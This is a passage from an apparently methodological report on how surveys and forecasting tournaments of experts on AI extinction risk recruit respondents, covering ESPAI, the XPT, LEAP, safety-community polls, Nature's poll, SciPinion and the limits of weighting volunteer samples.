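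The team could also use the second answers to see how many people who give extinction a 10% chance name it as their greatest worry, which no existing survey shows. They could then test Thomas Dietterich's complaint that ESPAI's questions promote the idea of an existential threat. If 3% name extinction when the open question comes first but 10% do so after giving a probability for it, he is right that asking for a probability puts the idea in people's heads.

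This experiment measures only the effect of the question. To measure the effect of recruitment, the team would also have to randomise the invitation. Half the people on the list would receive an unpaid invitation like UCL's, and the others a vague one like ESPAI's with an offer of $50. With two invitations and two opening questions, there would be four groups, one for each cell of the table at the start of this discussion.

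At response rates of 4.3% and 15%, getting 1,000 answers in each group would take about 60,000 invitations and $100,000 in payments. UCL's list of 165,226 authors is long enough. The team could also record which authors had published at ESPAI's six venues, to separate the effect of the sampling frame from the effect of the invitation. The results still wouldn't show what people who ignored both invitations think.

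A simpler step would be to add UCL's open question to the next round of ESPAI. AI Impacts has now released results from the 2024 round. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that researchers find advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That round is closer in time to UCL's fieldwork than the 2023 survey is, but its questions still differ from UCL's.

### How other teams found their experts

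Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) drew their sample from Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and invited only corresponding authors, the people who handle correspondence about a paper. O'Donovan and colleagues invited every author and suggest that this made little difference to the response rate, because the two surveys' rates were so close. The comparison can't establish that, because the surveys also used different databases and questions and may have counted responses differently. Even with equal response rates, the two groups could hold different opinions. If corresponding authors are often the senior members of a team, Bao's sample contains fewer of the doctoral students who are common on UCL's and ESPAI's lists.

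Bao and colleagues used latent profile analysis to group people who gave similar patterns of answers. The largest group of AI scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. This helps explain why surveys can seem to contradict each other, since these people look optimistic when asked whether benefits outweigh risks and worried when asked only about risks.

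The Pew Research Center's 2025 report compares the public with 1,013 people it calls "AI experts". Pew drew its sample of the public from a panel it had recruited at random from US adults. In August 2024, 5,410 of the 5,961 panel members it selected answered, a response rate of 91%. But most people invited to join the panel had refused or had since left, and counting them lowers the cumulative response rate to 3%. That is lower than any of UCL's three rates, but Pew's sample of the public is probably better because Pew knows a lot about its panel members and can weight their answers to match the US population.

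Those rates apply only to the public. If one US adult in a thousand were an AI expert, the 5,410 adults surveyed would include about five, so Pew had to find its experts some other way. Experts' answers are also much harder to weight, because no census records the age, employer or specialism of AI experts. Pew asked its experts about AI's effects on society and about regulation, not about extinction, so a difference between its results and ESPAI's would not show disagreement about the probability of catastrophe.

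The AAAI survey got its 475 responses from the association's own members, so it left out researchers who never joined. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who expects AGI to need a new method can agree with them and also with the 51% in the UCL survey who called AGI inevitable. In the AAAI survey, 77% preferred designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to pursuing AGI directly. Few people would argue for an unacceptable profile, so the wording could have produced much of that majority in any sample.

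Two earlier surveys used narrower lists. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues got a 20% response rate from NeurIPS and ICML authors, close to ESPAI's rates when it sampled from the same two conferences. Like ESPAI, they mentioned extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Their survey differs from ESPAI in fewer ways than UCL's does, so it is a better check on ESPAI.

The 2022 survey of language-processing researchers is a poorer check. Of the 6,323 people in its target population, 327 answered. Its question was also about a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, which could happen without human extinction, so even in a perfect sample, respondents could express more concern on that question than on ESPAI's.

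The November 2026 survey that Sandle reported found a majority for slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but it can't show whether researchers have become more worried since 2024. That would require knowing who was invited and how many of them answered. It would also require an earlier survey that asked the same question, because people can support a slowdown over jobs or misinformation without expecting extinction.

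## What happens when respondents come through forecasting and effective altruism networks?

AI Impacts and the UCL team both started from a list of published authors. Other widely quoted estimates of extinction risk come from people whom organisers reached through blogs, institutions and acquaintances, often in two overlapping communities. *Effective altruism* is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them have concluded that preventing human extinction is among the best ways to do it. The *rationalist community* grew up around blogs about clear thinking, especially LessWrong, and its members have argued about catastrophe from AI since the 2000s. Many of the same people take part in *forecasting tournaments*, where participants estimate the probability of future events and organisers score the estimates for accuracy.

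### How a network passes on its opinions

Suppose 20% of AI researchers are concerned about extinction. Suppose also that, because people tend to know others who think as they do, 60% of a concerned researcher's acquaintances in the field are concerned, compared with 10% of an unconcerned researcher's. A survey team posts a link on a blog and asks each reader to pass it to one acquaintance. Of the AI researchers who read the blog, 80% are concerned.

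Of those acquaintances, 50% are concerned (60% of 80%, plus 10% of 20%). If they pass the link on in turn, the next group is 35% concerned and the one after that 27.5%. The share gets closer to the true 20% with each round, but a team that stopped after one round of referrals would report 65% across both groups, more than three times the true share. These figures assume that everyone answers. If concerned people were twice as likely to answer as others, 67% of the acquaintances who responded would be concerned, rather than 50%.

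Most of this error is coverage error. A researcher who doesn't read the blog or know anyone who does has no chance of an invitation, however many reminders the team sends. The same process can make the estimate too low if the link starts among people who find the subject silly.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from June to October 2022. (Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with FRI, swaps these two numbers.) The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to similar estimates, but this didn't happen, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

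To find experts, FRI contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. A notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and asked readers to share it. In the notice, Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, endorsed taking part as a very high-impact activity. In leverage-salience terms, his endorsement would attract people who already shared his priorities but would not sway a chemist who had never heard of him.

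Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and FRI offered places to those with the most expertise. The 80 experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate, plus 15 "general" experts who studied long-run risks to humanity.

Participants had to spend at least three hours a week on the tournament for 12 to 16 weeks. The notice offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The minimum payment for the minimum work came to about $42 to $56 an hour, while ESPAI paid nearly $190 an hour to a respondent who took the median time. A busy AI researcher with no particular interest in extinction risk had little financial reason to join.

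About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk.

Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, with prizes for well-argued explanations. FRI counted any case in which AI reduced the human population below 5,000 as AI-caused extinction.

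| Group | People answering | Median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 29 | 3% |
| Experts on other risks, such as nuclear and biological | At most 33 | 2% |
| General existential-risk experts | At most 15 | 4.75% |

The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This probably had little effect on the AI experts' median, because 29 of the 32 recorded an extinction forecast. Unless AI experts dropped out far less often than the other experts, most of those who left had entered a forecast first. Dropout is a bigger problem for the debate between the two groups, since people who had left could no longer persuade anyone or change their own minds.

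The effective altruist ties could matter more. The AI experts' answers included two extremely low estimates. The rest ranged from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If 42% of this group had been to a meetup, that is about 12 people. In the most extreme case, they gave the 12 highest estimates, and removing them would lower the median from 3% to something like 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' figure. If their estimates were no higher than anyone else's, removing them would change little. A breakdown of estimates by meetup attendance would narrow this range, though going to one meetup is a much weaker tie than working at an organisation funded by effective altruists.

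### An estimate from outside machine learning

The median of 2% from experts on other risks is one of the few numerical estimates of AI extinction risk from scientists and specialists who don't work on AI. It is lower than the AI experts' 3% but about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Members of the public who answered the same question had the same median of 2%.

If technical knowledge of AI made people much more or much less worried, the AI experts' answers should have differed more from the other specialists'. But with about 30 people in each group and such a wide spread of answers, chance could have produced the gap between 2% and 3%, or hidden a larger one.

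FRI recruited the specialists through the same process as the AI experts. They had applied to spend months thinking about human extinction, and FRI had found some of them through organisations that work on it. For this reason, FRI later warned readers not to treat its biological-risk experts as representative of their field. A virologist who studies influenza vaccines and has never thought about extinction would have been unlikely to see the advertisement, apply or win a place. The 2% therefore comes from a few dozen catastrophe specialists rather than from biologists or physicists in general.

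Even catastrophe specialists may estimate AI risk too low or too high. Someone who has spent a career on nuclear war might find AI speculative by comparison, or might be unusually ready to believe that a technology can end civilisation.

One reader of the results suggested that personality played a part. Joining a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for a scientist, so the scientists who joined may be unusually open to strange ideas, including extinction by AI. The reader took the experts' dropout rate as a sign that many had doubts about joining. To test the personality explanation, FRI could give each participant a standard personality questionnaire. It could also recruit a third group, neither experts nor superforecasters, for whom joining a long tournament would be as unusual as it is for scientists.

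### A panel of prominent experts

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. Its members answer new questions roughly once a month. FRI chooses them for their prominence, looking for highly cited computer scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential people in policy organisations.

At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters. Forty-one of the computer scientists were professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

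Concern about extinction probably had less influence on who joined LEAP than on who joined the XPT, because most of LEAP's questions are about topics such as employment, drug discovery and electricity use. Effective altruism networks are still represented, however. People in AI policy make up 35% of the experts, and some of their employers, such as GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, grew out of effective altruist institutions. Others, such as AI Now, are better known for criticising the power of technology companies. LEAP also chooses people by prominence, which gives most working researchers no chance of selection, so its median isn't an estimate for AI researchers as a whole.

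The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's newest risk estimates, from a survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panel members gave separate answers for a world where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant and one where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

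| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause by 2100.

The XPT had a nearly identical question, and its AI experts' median answer was 12% by 2100. Most people's overall estimate should lie between their answers for slow and rapid progress, which would put the LEAP experts' overall median between 2% and 10%. They therefore seem less worried than the XPT's AI experts were in 2022, despite four years of fast progress in between. One would expect this difference if the XPT's recruitment had favoured worried people. But only 30 AI experts answered the XPT question, and LEAP's median also includes economists and policy specialists.

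Neither figure is comparable to Grace and colleagues' 5% median for ESPAI. That median is for human extinction or permanent disempowerment, whereas these figures are for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, which would leave more than seven billion people alive.

LEAP also offers some evidence on whether a person's field affects their forecasts. In the first three rounds, FRI made 408 pairwise comparisons of forecasts by computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in 32 (7.8%). Chance alone would produce about 20. Sharp differences between the professions should have produced far more. However, these forecasts were about AI's progress and use, and people who agree on those can still disagree about whether AI will kill anyone. Some groups also had only about 70 people, so the comparisons could have missed moderate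 differences.

### Does choosing superforecasters select for low estimates?

Tournament organisers identify superforecasters by their accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Most of these questions resolve without anything dramatic happening, so this selection method could favour people who habitually give dramatic events very low probabilities.

Suppose a tournament covers 20 unrelated dramatic events, each with a true probability of 5%. One forecaster says 5% every time and another says 1%. Organisers commonly score forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a lower total is better. None of the events happens 36% of the time, and the forecaster who said 1% then wins despite being wrong by a factor of five. If even one event happens, the forecaster who said 5% wins. Over hundreds of questions the better forecaster should score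 better, but no forecaster has been scored on hundreds of questions about human extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that simple rules did well in the XPT partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur, or trends that continued. Before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that slow feedback on accuracy makes the usual tournament format a poor fit for existential risk.

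Skill at short-range forecasting does not seem to explain low risk estimates in the XPT, because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts performed equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress, even though the two groups' estimates of extinction risk had differed by a factor of eight.

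This weakens both the case for preferring the superforecasters' figure and the case for dismissing it. A commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects to the general claim that superforecasters beat experts. In the main study behind that claim, researchers combined the two groups' forecasts by different methods, so the results weren't directly comparable.

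Superforecasters also have their own network. FRI couldn't wait for the outcomes of questions about 2050 and 2100, so it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Hadshar reports that people who did this well tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median extinction risk of 0.24% by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group, though that fifth was only five people.

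Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. As Hadshar acknowledges, superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their higher scores may therefore reflect familiarity rather than an understanding of others' reasoning that also helps them judge the risk. Shared habits of mind would also make 88 superforecasters less informative than 88 people who had reached their views independently.

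Part of the gap came from different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median extinction risk by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was then six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The remaining gap must have other causes, such as different views about what AI systems would do or how well people would respond.

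Superforecasters don't give lower probabilities than experts for every kind of harm. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. Superforecasters' lower estimates seem to be specific to extreme outcomes, where there is no track record to show whether they are right.

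### Surveys within the safety community

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit, which is a small gathering of leaders in the field.

| | Bensinger, 2021 | Summit, 2026 |
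|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | MIRI researchers, recent OpenAI leavers and staff at five other organisations | Summit attendees |
| Answers | 44 of about 117 (38%) | 59 who agreed to publication |
| Outcome | A future drastically less valuable than it could have been, because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
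| Median | 30% | 25% |
| Mean | About 40% | 34% |

The two medians can't show whether the safety community became less worried between 2021 and 2026, because the questions differed. Bensinger's question had no deadline and included outcomes much milder than extinction. One respondent noted that a wonderful future could count as "drastically less" valuable if an even better one had been possible. The summit's question set a deadline and named a worse outcome, but it didn't specify AI as the cause. One attendee attributed most of their probability to the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation.

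Bensinger's survey had a 38% response rate, more than twice ESPAI's, but nearly everyone on his list had chosen to work on long-term risks from AI. Even if all 117 people on the list had answered, the survey would have covered only people at a handful of organisations.

The denominator of 117 is also uncertain, because it includes a guess about how many people in an 85-person OpenAI Slack channel fitted Bensinger's description. A colleague had posted the link there and asked only those people to answer. No respondent gave DeepMind as an affiliation, although Bensinger had contacted DeepMind.

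People who gave higher probabilities in Bensinger's survey tended to write more comments. This suggests that, even among specialists, more worried people are more willing to put effort into a questionnaire, though it doesn't prove that they were more likely to answer. Some respondents may also feel pressure to understate their probabilities. One commenter on the results had worried that giving honest probabilities in an earlier survey of researchers would make the community look strange, but gave them anyway. In conversation with people who might be put off by high probabilities of powerful AI arriving soon, the same person had unintentionally given unusually low ones.

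The median answer in the summit survey was 25%, but answers varied widely. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 respondents said 70% or more. The organisers acknowledge that these figures leave out anyone who answered but refused to have their answers published.

A critic of the summit survey argued that the process was circular, because the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a set of ideas, recommended memos by central figures who held those ideas, and then presented the attendees' answers as the opinions of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had soon replaced the organisers' choices on the reading list. The criticism mainly concerned a question about how to divide resources, and one of the recommended memos could easily have changed a person's answer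 to it. It applies less to the extinction estimates, which most attendees had presumably formed years earlier.

Other commenters said that the summit underrepresented several groups who care about existential risk, including MIRI, activists who want to pause AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. More people from the first two groups would probably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it. So the 25% could be too low or too high for the safety community, though it is almost certainly higher than the figure for AI researchers in general.

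### Do people worry because they study the risk?

Safety specialists might give high estimates of AI risk because people who already feared AI chose to study it, or because they know the arguments and evidence better than anyone else. If the first explanation is right, their estimates are weak evidence about the risk. If the second is right, a representative sample of AI researchers would dilute the best-informed opinions with those of people who had barely considered the question.

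Field found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned, which fits both explanations. A study that followed people over time would provide better evidence. Suppose a team surveys 1,000 doctoral students as they begin machine-learning degrees, and 100 of them later go into AI safety. At the start, the future safety researchers estimate the risk at 15% on average, and the others at 4%. Five years later, the averages are 25% and 5%. Eleven points of the final 20-point gap existed before anyone specialised, and the other 9 appeared afterwards.

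Those 9 points wouldn't all come from knowledge. A student who joins a safety group also gets new friends, a new employer and a career that depends on the problem being serious. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the XPT's strongest believers in AI risk expected other participants' long-range AI forecasts to be higher than they were. People whose colleagues are mostly worried could easily make that mistake. Bensinger made a similar one about his own field when he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a drastic loss of value from unsolved safety problems. On the closest question in his survey, 11 of the 19 who qualified (58%) did so. He thought opinions had probably shifted since he first made the prediction in 2017.

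Before-and-after studies have had mixed results. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement had referred the concerned participants. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement, also funded the project. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

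If the sceptics' estimates had been low only because they didn't know the arguments, 80 hours should have raised them by more than 0.02 percentage points. The sceptics could also summarise the other side's case well. But Rosenberg and colleagues had recruited both groups because they disagreed strongly, and people with strong opinions are unlikely to change them. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

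The disagreement seemed to depend on the participants' starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

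By contrast, a single event at Harvard was enough to change people's answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of 89 people who answered both questionnaires rose from 50% to 70%. These attendees were self-selected, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the rise would have lasted a month, or how much came from people giving the answer that seemed expected of them. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of the arguments depends heavily on who hears them, so selection and learning aren't fully separate explanations.

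A lottery could better separate the effect of joining these networks from differences in who joins. AI safety fellowships often have more qualified applicants than places. If a fellowship admitted some of them at random, the winners and losers should start with about the same average level of concern. Suppose that two years later the winners give an average risk estimate of 25%, the losers 18% and ordinary AI researchers 5%. The 7-point gap between winners and losers would be the fellowship's effect. Most of the 13-point gap between losers and ordinary researchers would reflect who applies, though some could come from what the losers learned elsewhere. The survey team would have to work hard to get answers from the losers, who have less reason to reply.

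The team could separate knowledge from social influence by randomly assigning a second group of applicants to study the same material alone, along with the best sceptical replies. It could also offer a paid version to a random sample of AI researchers who never applied, since arguments that persuade applicants might not persuade their colleagues.

Even a perfect experiment would show only that studying the subject changes people's estimates, not whether it makes them more accurate, because a course can persuade people of something false. Checking the estimates against events won't help much either. As Astral Codex Ten points out, survival until 2100 would barely distinguish a 3% forecast of extinction from a 0.4% one. In the XPT, the exact median chance of survival was 99.62% among superforecasters and 97% among AI experts, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only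 1.03 to 1.

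## What can open polls and volunteer panels of scientists tell us?

Some polls that reach scientists outside AI research also rely on volunteers. In *Nature*'s June 2026 poll, almost 48% of 1,907 scientists felt negative about AI. The poll drew many more people than the forecasting tournaments did, but whether it represents the opinions of scientists in general depends on how those people came to take part.

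Opt-in surveys of scientists come in at least three forms. A *reader poll* is open to anyone who sees the link, for example on a journal's website. A *standing panel* is a pool of people who have signed up to receive surveys. A *community questionnaire* circulates through blogs, forums and mailing lists, and colleagues pass it on.

### Why the usual statistics don't apply

Nobody knows how many people saw an open link, so 1,907 answers to a reader poll could come from 9.5% of 20,000 readers or less than 0.1% of 2 million. A community questionnaire has the same problem when people forward it.

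A company that runs a standing panel knows how many members it invited, so it can calculate a participation rate. But AAPOR points out that this rate depends on how the company manages its list. If the company invites 21,000 members and 420 answer, the rate is 2%. If it had first deleted 14,000 inactive members, the same 420 answers would have given a rate of 6% without changing the survey's results. AAPOR treats the participation rate as a measure of the panel's efficiency and sees little sense in using it to judge nonresponse error.

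Researchers can learn more from a survey that starts from a list, even if few people answer, because they can compare the people who answered with those who didn't. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes one such survey, which used a list of 121,640 preprints to invite their authors to judge research ideas written by AI. 6,749 scientists did so.

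A margin of error describes how much a result would vary by chance if a team drew many random samples from the same population. For 48% of 1,907 people, the usual formula gives about 2.2 percentage points either way. Anyone can do this calculation for a reader poll, but the margin doesn't apply because nobody drew the respondents at random.

*AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (Baker, Blumberg and colleagues, 2010) reprints a statement in which AAPOR calls margins of sampling error for opt-in surveys misleading. The objection also applies when a company draws a random sample from its own volunteers, because nobody knows how the volunteers differ from the target population. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) reports that AAPOR's code does let a team publish a measure of precision for an opt-in survey if it explains the statistical model behind the figure and how it checked the assumptions.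 The reliability of that figure depends on the model.

Open polls can be badly wrong. Before the US presidential election of 2000, various web polls showed Alan Keyes, Orrin Hatch or Steve Forbes as the favourite for the Republican nomination. AAPOR noted at the time that no scientifically conducted poll had supported any of these results, and George W. Bush won the nomination.

### *Nature*'s poll of 1,907 scientists

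Besides the 48% who felt negative about AI, 30% felt positive and 22% neutral, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. A quarter of respondents used AI models for research every day, 26% every week and 15% every month, while 34% never used them. The news report omits how *Nature* invited respondents and what their disciplines were.

If *Nature* used an open link, people with strong feelings about AI probably answered more often than others. A scientist who has just reviewed a manuscript full of invented references has a reason to fill in the poll, and so does one who can now use AI to finish an analysis in a day instead of a month. The table shows what the true split among *Nature*'s readers would be under different assumptions about who answered.

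| Who was twice as likely to answer | Negative | Positive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 48% | 30% | 22% |
| People with negative or positive feelings | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| People with negative feelings only | 32% | 39% | 29% |
| People with positive feelings only | 56% | 18% | 26% |

If scientists with negative feelings and those with positive feelings are equally keen to answer, the poll exaggerates how divided scientists are, but negative feelings still outnumber positive ones by 1.6 to 1. If those with negative feelings are more than 1.6 times as likely to answer as those with positive feelings, then positive feelings are more common among scientists as a whole. The large vaccine surveys had a difference in response rates of about that size or more, and collecting hundreds of thousands of answers did not correct it.

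The figure of 34% who never use AI could be too high or too low. Some people who refuse to use AI on principle will want to say so, which would raise the figure, while a field botanist who has never needed AI may skip the poll, assuming it is meant for others, which would lower it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and its collaborators, found that nearly half of more than 600 scientists used some form of AI every day, about twice the share in *Nature*'s poll. Some of that gap may come from differences in the questions, since "some form of AI" covers more than AI models used for research.

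Self-selection can also favour enthusiasts. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. In *Nature*'s poll, only 23% thought AI was having a positive effect on scientific research. These results don't directly contradict each other, because a person can expect AI to speed up discovery and still think its effect so far has been bad. But few scientists who dislike AI would have signed up for the ChatGPT plan. 许悦 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news article about the study, puts the number surveyed at 251 and notes that the participants were already interested in using AI.

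Neither the 48% nor the 34% measures belief in catastrophe. The Daily Caller News Foundation mentions no question about extinction. The calls it mentions for Congress to guard against biological threats from AI came from security experts and company executives, not from the poll. Anywhere from none to all of the 48% might give extinction at least a 10% chance. Not using AI is an even weaker sign of fear, because people also avoid tools that are useless to them or that their employer forbids.

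### SciPinion's standing panel

SciPinion recruits scientists to give expert opinions to companies, government agencies and non-profit organisations. SciPinion's *Collectively Shape the Future* reports that its network has more than 21,000 vetted experts. Scientists can register themselves, and when a client needs expertise that the network lacks, SciPinion looks for people with relevant publications. Everyone in the network chose to join, including the people SciPinion sought out.

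SciPinion advertises for experts in toxicology, risk assessment, epidemiology, pathology, regulatory affairs and "many others". Its recent work is in similar fields. SciPinion's *Access and Contribute to the Collective Wisdom* announces a five-expert review of whether vinyl acetate monomer, a chemical used in paints and adhesives, causes cancer and a six-expert review of the health effects of 1,3-butadiene. A poll of the whole network could easily over-represent people who assess chemical hazards for a living. They might worry more about AI than other scientists do because they study harm, or less because much of their work involves finding levels of exposure that pose no significant risk.

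SciPinion pays experts who apply and are selected for its peer reviews, and says it has paid out millions in total. On its front page, it lists polls separately, as a way for members to share their expertise, and mentions earnings only for the review panels. If the polls are unpaid, they depend more on members' interest in the topic than ESPAI did with its $50 reward. Members who joined for the review fees may also ignore the polls.

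SciPinion has polled its members about AI every year since 2023, but the results are hard to interpret as a trend if different members answer each time. Suppose 40% of members are worried every year, and in the first year worried and unworried members are equally likely to answer. If alarming news later makes worried members twice as likely to answer as the others, the reported share rises from 40% to 57%. SciPinion could check for this by comparing the answers of members who took part in every round.

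One clear advantage of a vetted panel over an anonymous link is that its members are probably human and probably scientists. Langer cites Zhang and colleagues (2026), who tested several general-purpose online panels and found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases, and in 41% of cases in one panel. SciPinion's checks should keep most bots out, but they can't make its members typical of scientists.

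### A questionnaire that doesn't try to be representative

In *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026), Mark Hagen, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, asked mathematicians how they felt about AI's effect on their field. He offered versions with six and 14 open-ended questions, some of them about the respondent's place in the profession and the economy. He asked readers to share the link, and wrote that the questionnaire "isn't intended as a rigorous survey, and definitely won't be".

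Hagen publishes the answers word for word, with or without the person's name, after checking that each person has some connection to mathematics research. He wants to help mathematicians organise their thoughts, and to let others read what they think and why. An open questionnaire suits that purpose well. One answer shows that at least one mathematician holds an opinion, though even a hundred wouldn't show how common the opinion is. The explanation may also contain a reason that no survey team had considered, which a team can then add to the answer options in a later survey.

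The features that make the exercise a good discussion would also make it a poor poll. Hagen recommends reading earlier answers before responding, so respondents may repeat or rebut them. Someone with an unpopular opinion may also hesitate to publish it, even anonymously, because Hagen still needs a name to verify their identity.

One reader commented that an anonymous multiple-choice survey would be more useful, with charts of opinion by career stage, country and home ownership. The reader was confused about what mathematicians thought, "beyond the few who are vocal about their opinions". Hagen replied that he understood other people were planning such a survey with help from social scientists. Multiple-choice answers would be easier to count, but if the organisers recruited through the same open link, most answers would still come from the vocal few. An identity check would exclude outsiders,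 but it would not bring in the mathematicians who had ignored the link.

Where organisers post a survey link can matter as much as what they ask. *Survey on AI Tools in Mathematics* (Li, 2025) was meant for mathematicians who didn't use AI as well as those who did, and offered a prize draw for three $30 gift cards. But the invitation appeared in a chat channel called "Machine Learning for Theorem Proving", which mathematicians with no interest in AI have little reason to visit. If Li's team posted it nowhere else, the results probably overstate how many mathematicians use AI.

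### When can weighting rescue a volunteer sample?

Suppose a team wants to know how many of 5,000 biologists and 5,000 physicists are concerned about extinction from AI. The true figures are 30% of the biologists and 10% of the physicists, or 20% overall. The team runs an open poll, which 9% of the biologists and 3% of the physicists answer. Within each discipline, concerned people are no more likely to answer than anyone else.

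The poll then has 450 biologists, 135 of them concerned, and 150 physicists, 15 of them concerned. The raw result is 25%, which is too high because biologists make up three-quarters of the respondents but only half of the population. To correct this, the team counts each biologist as two-thirds of a person and each physicist as two people. The weighted result is 20%, which is the correct figure for the population.

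Now suppose that concerned scientists in both disciplines are twice as likely to respond as their other colleagues. Among biologists, 12% of the concerned and 6% of the others respond. Among physicists, the rates are 4% and 2%.

| | Biologists | Physicists | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share concerned | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Concerned respondents | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other respondents | 210 | 90 | 300 |
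| Share of respondents concerned | 46% | 18% | 40% |

Weighting each discipline to half of the total gives 32%, the average of 46% and 18%. That is closer to the true figure than the raw 40%, but still 12 points too high. The weights correct the balance between biologists and physicists, but they can't do the same for worried and unworried biologists because the team doesn't know what that balance should be.

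Weighting can even make the result less accurate. If the physicists' and biologists' response rates had been swapped, the raw result would have been 26%, because the surplus of physicists would have partly offset the surplus of worried people. Weighting by discipline would remove only the surplus of physicists, raising the result to 32%.

The method therefore works only if, among people who share the traits used for weighting, opinion doesn't affect the chance of answering. Adding more traits can help. With *raking*, a team adjusts the weights for one trait after another, such as discipline, country and career stage, and repeats this until the sample matches the population on all of them. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025), in *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, warn that raking is unreliable if the chosen traits don't fully account for who takes part. OPRE (2024), a US government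 research office, similarly says that weights based on people's estimated chances of responding require strong assumptions.

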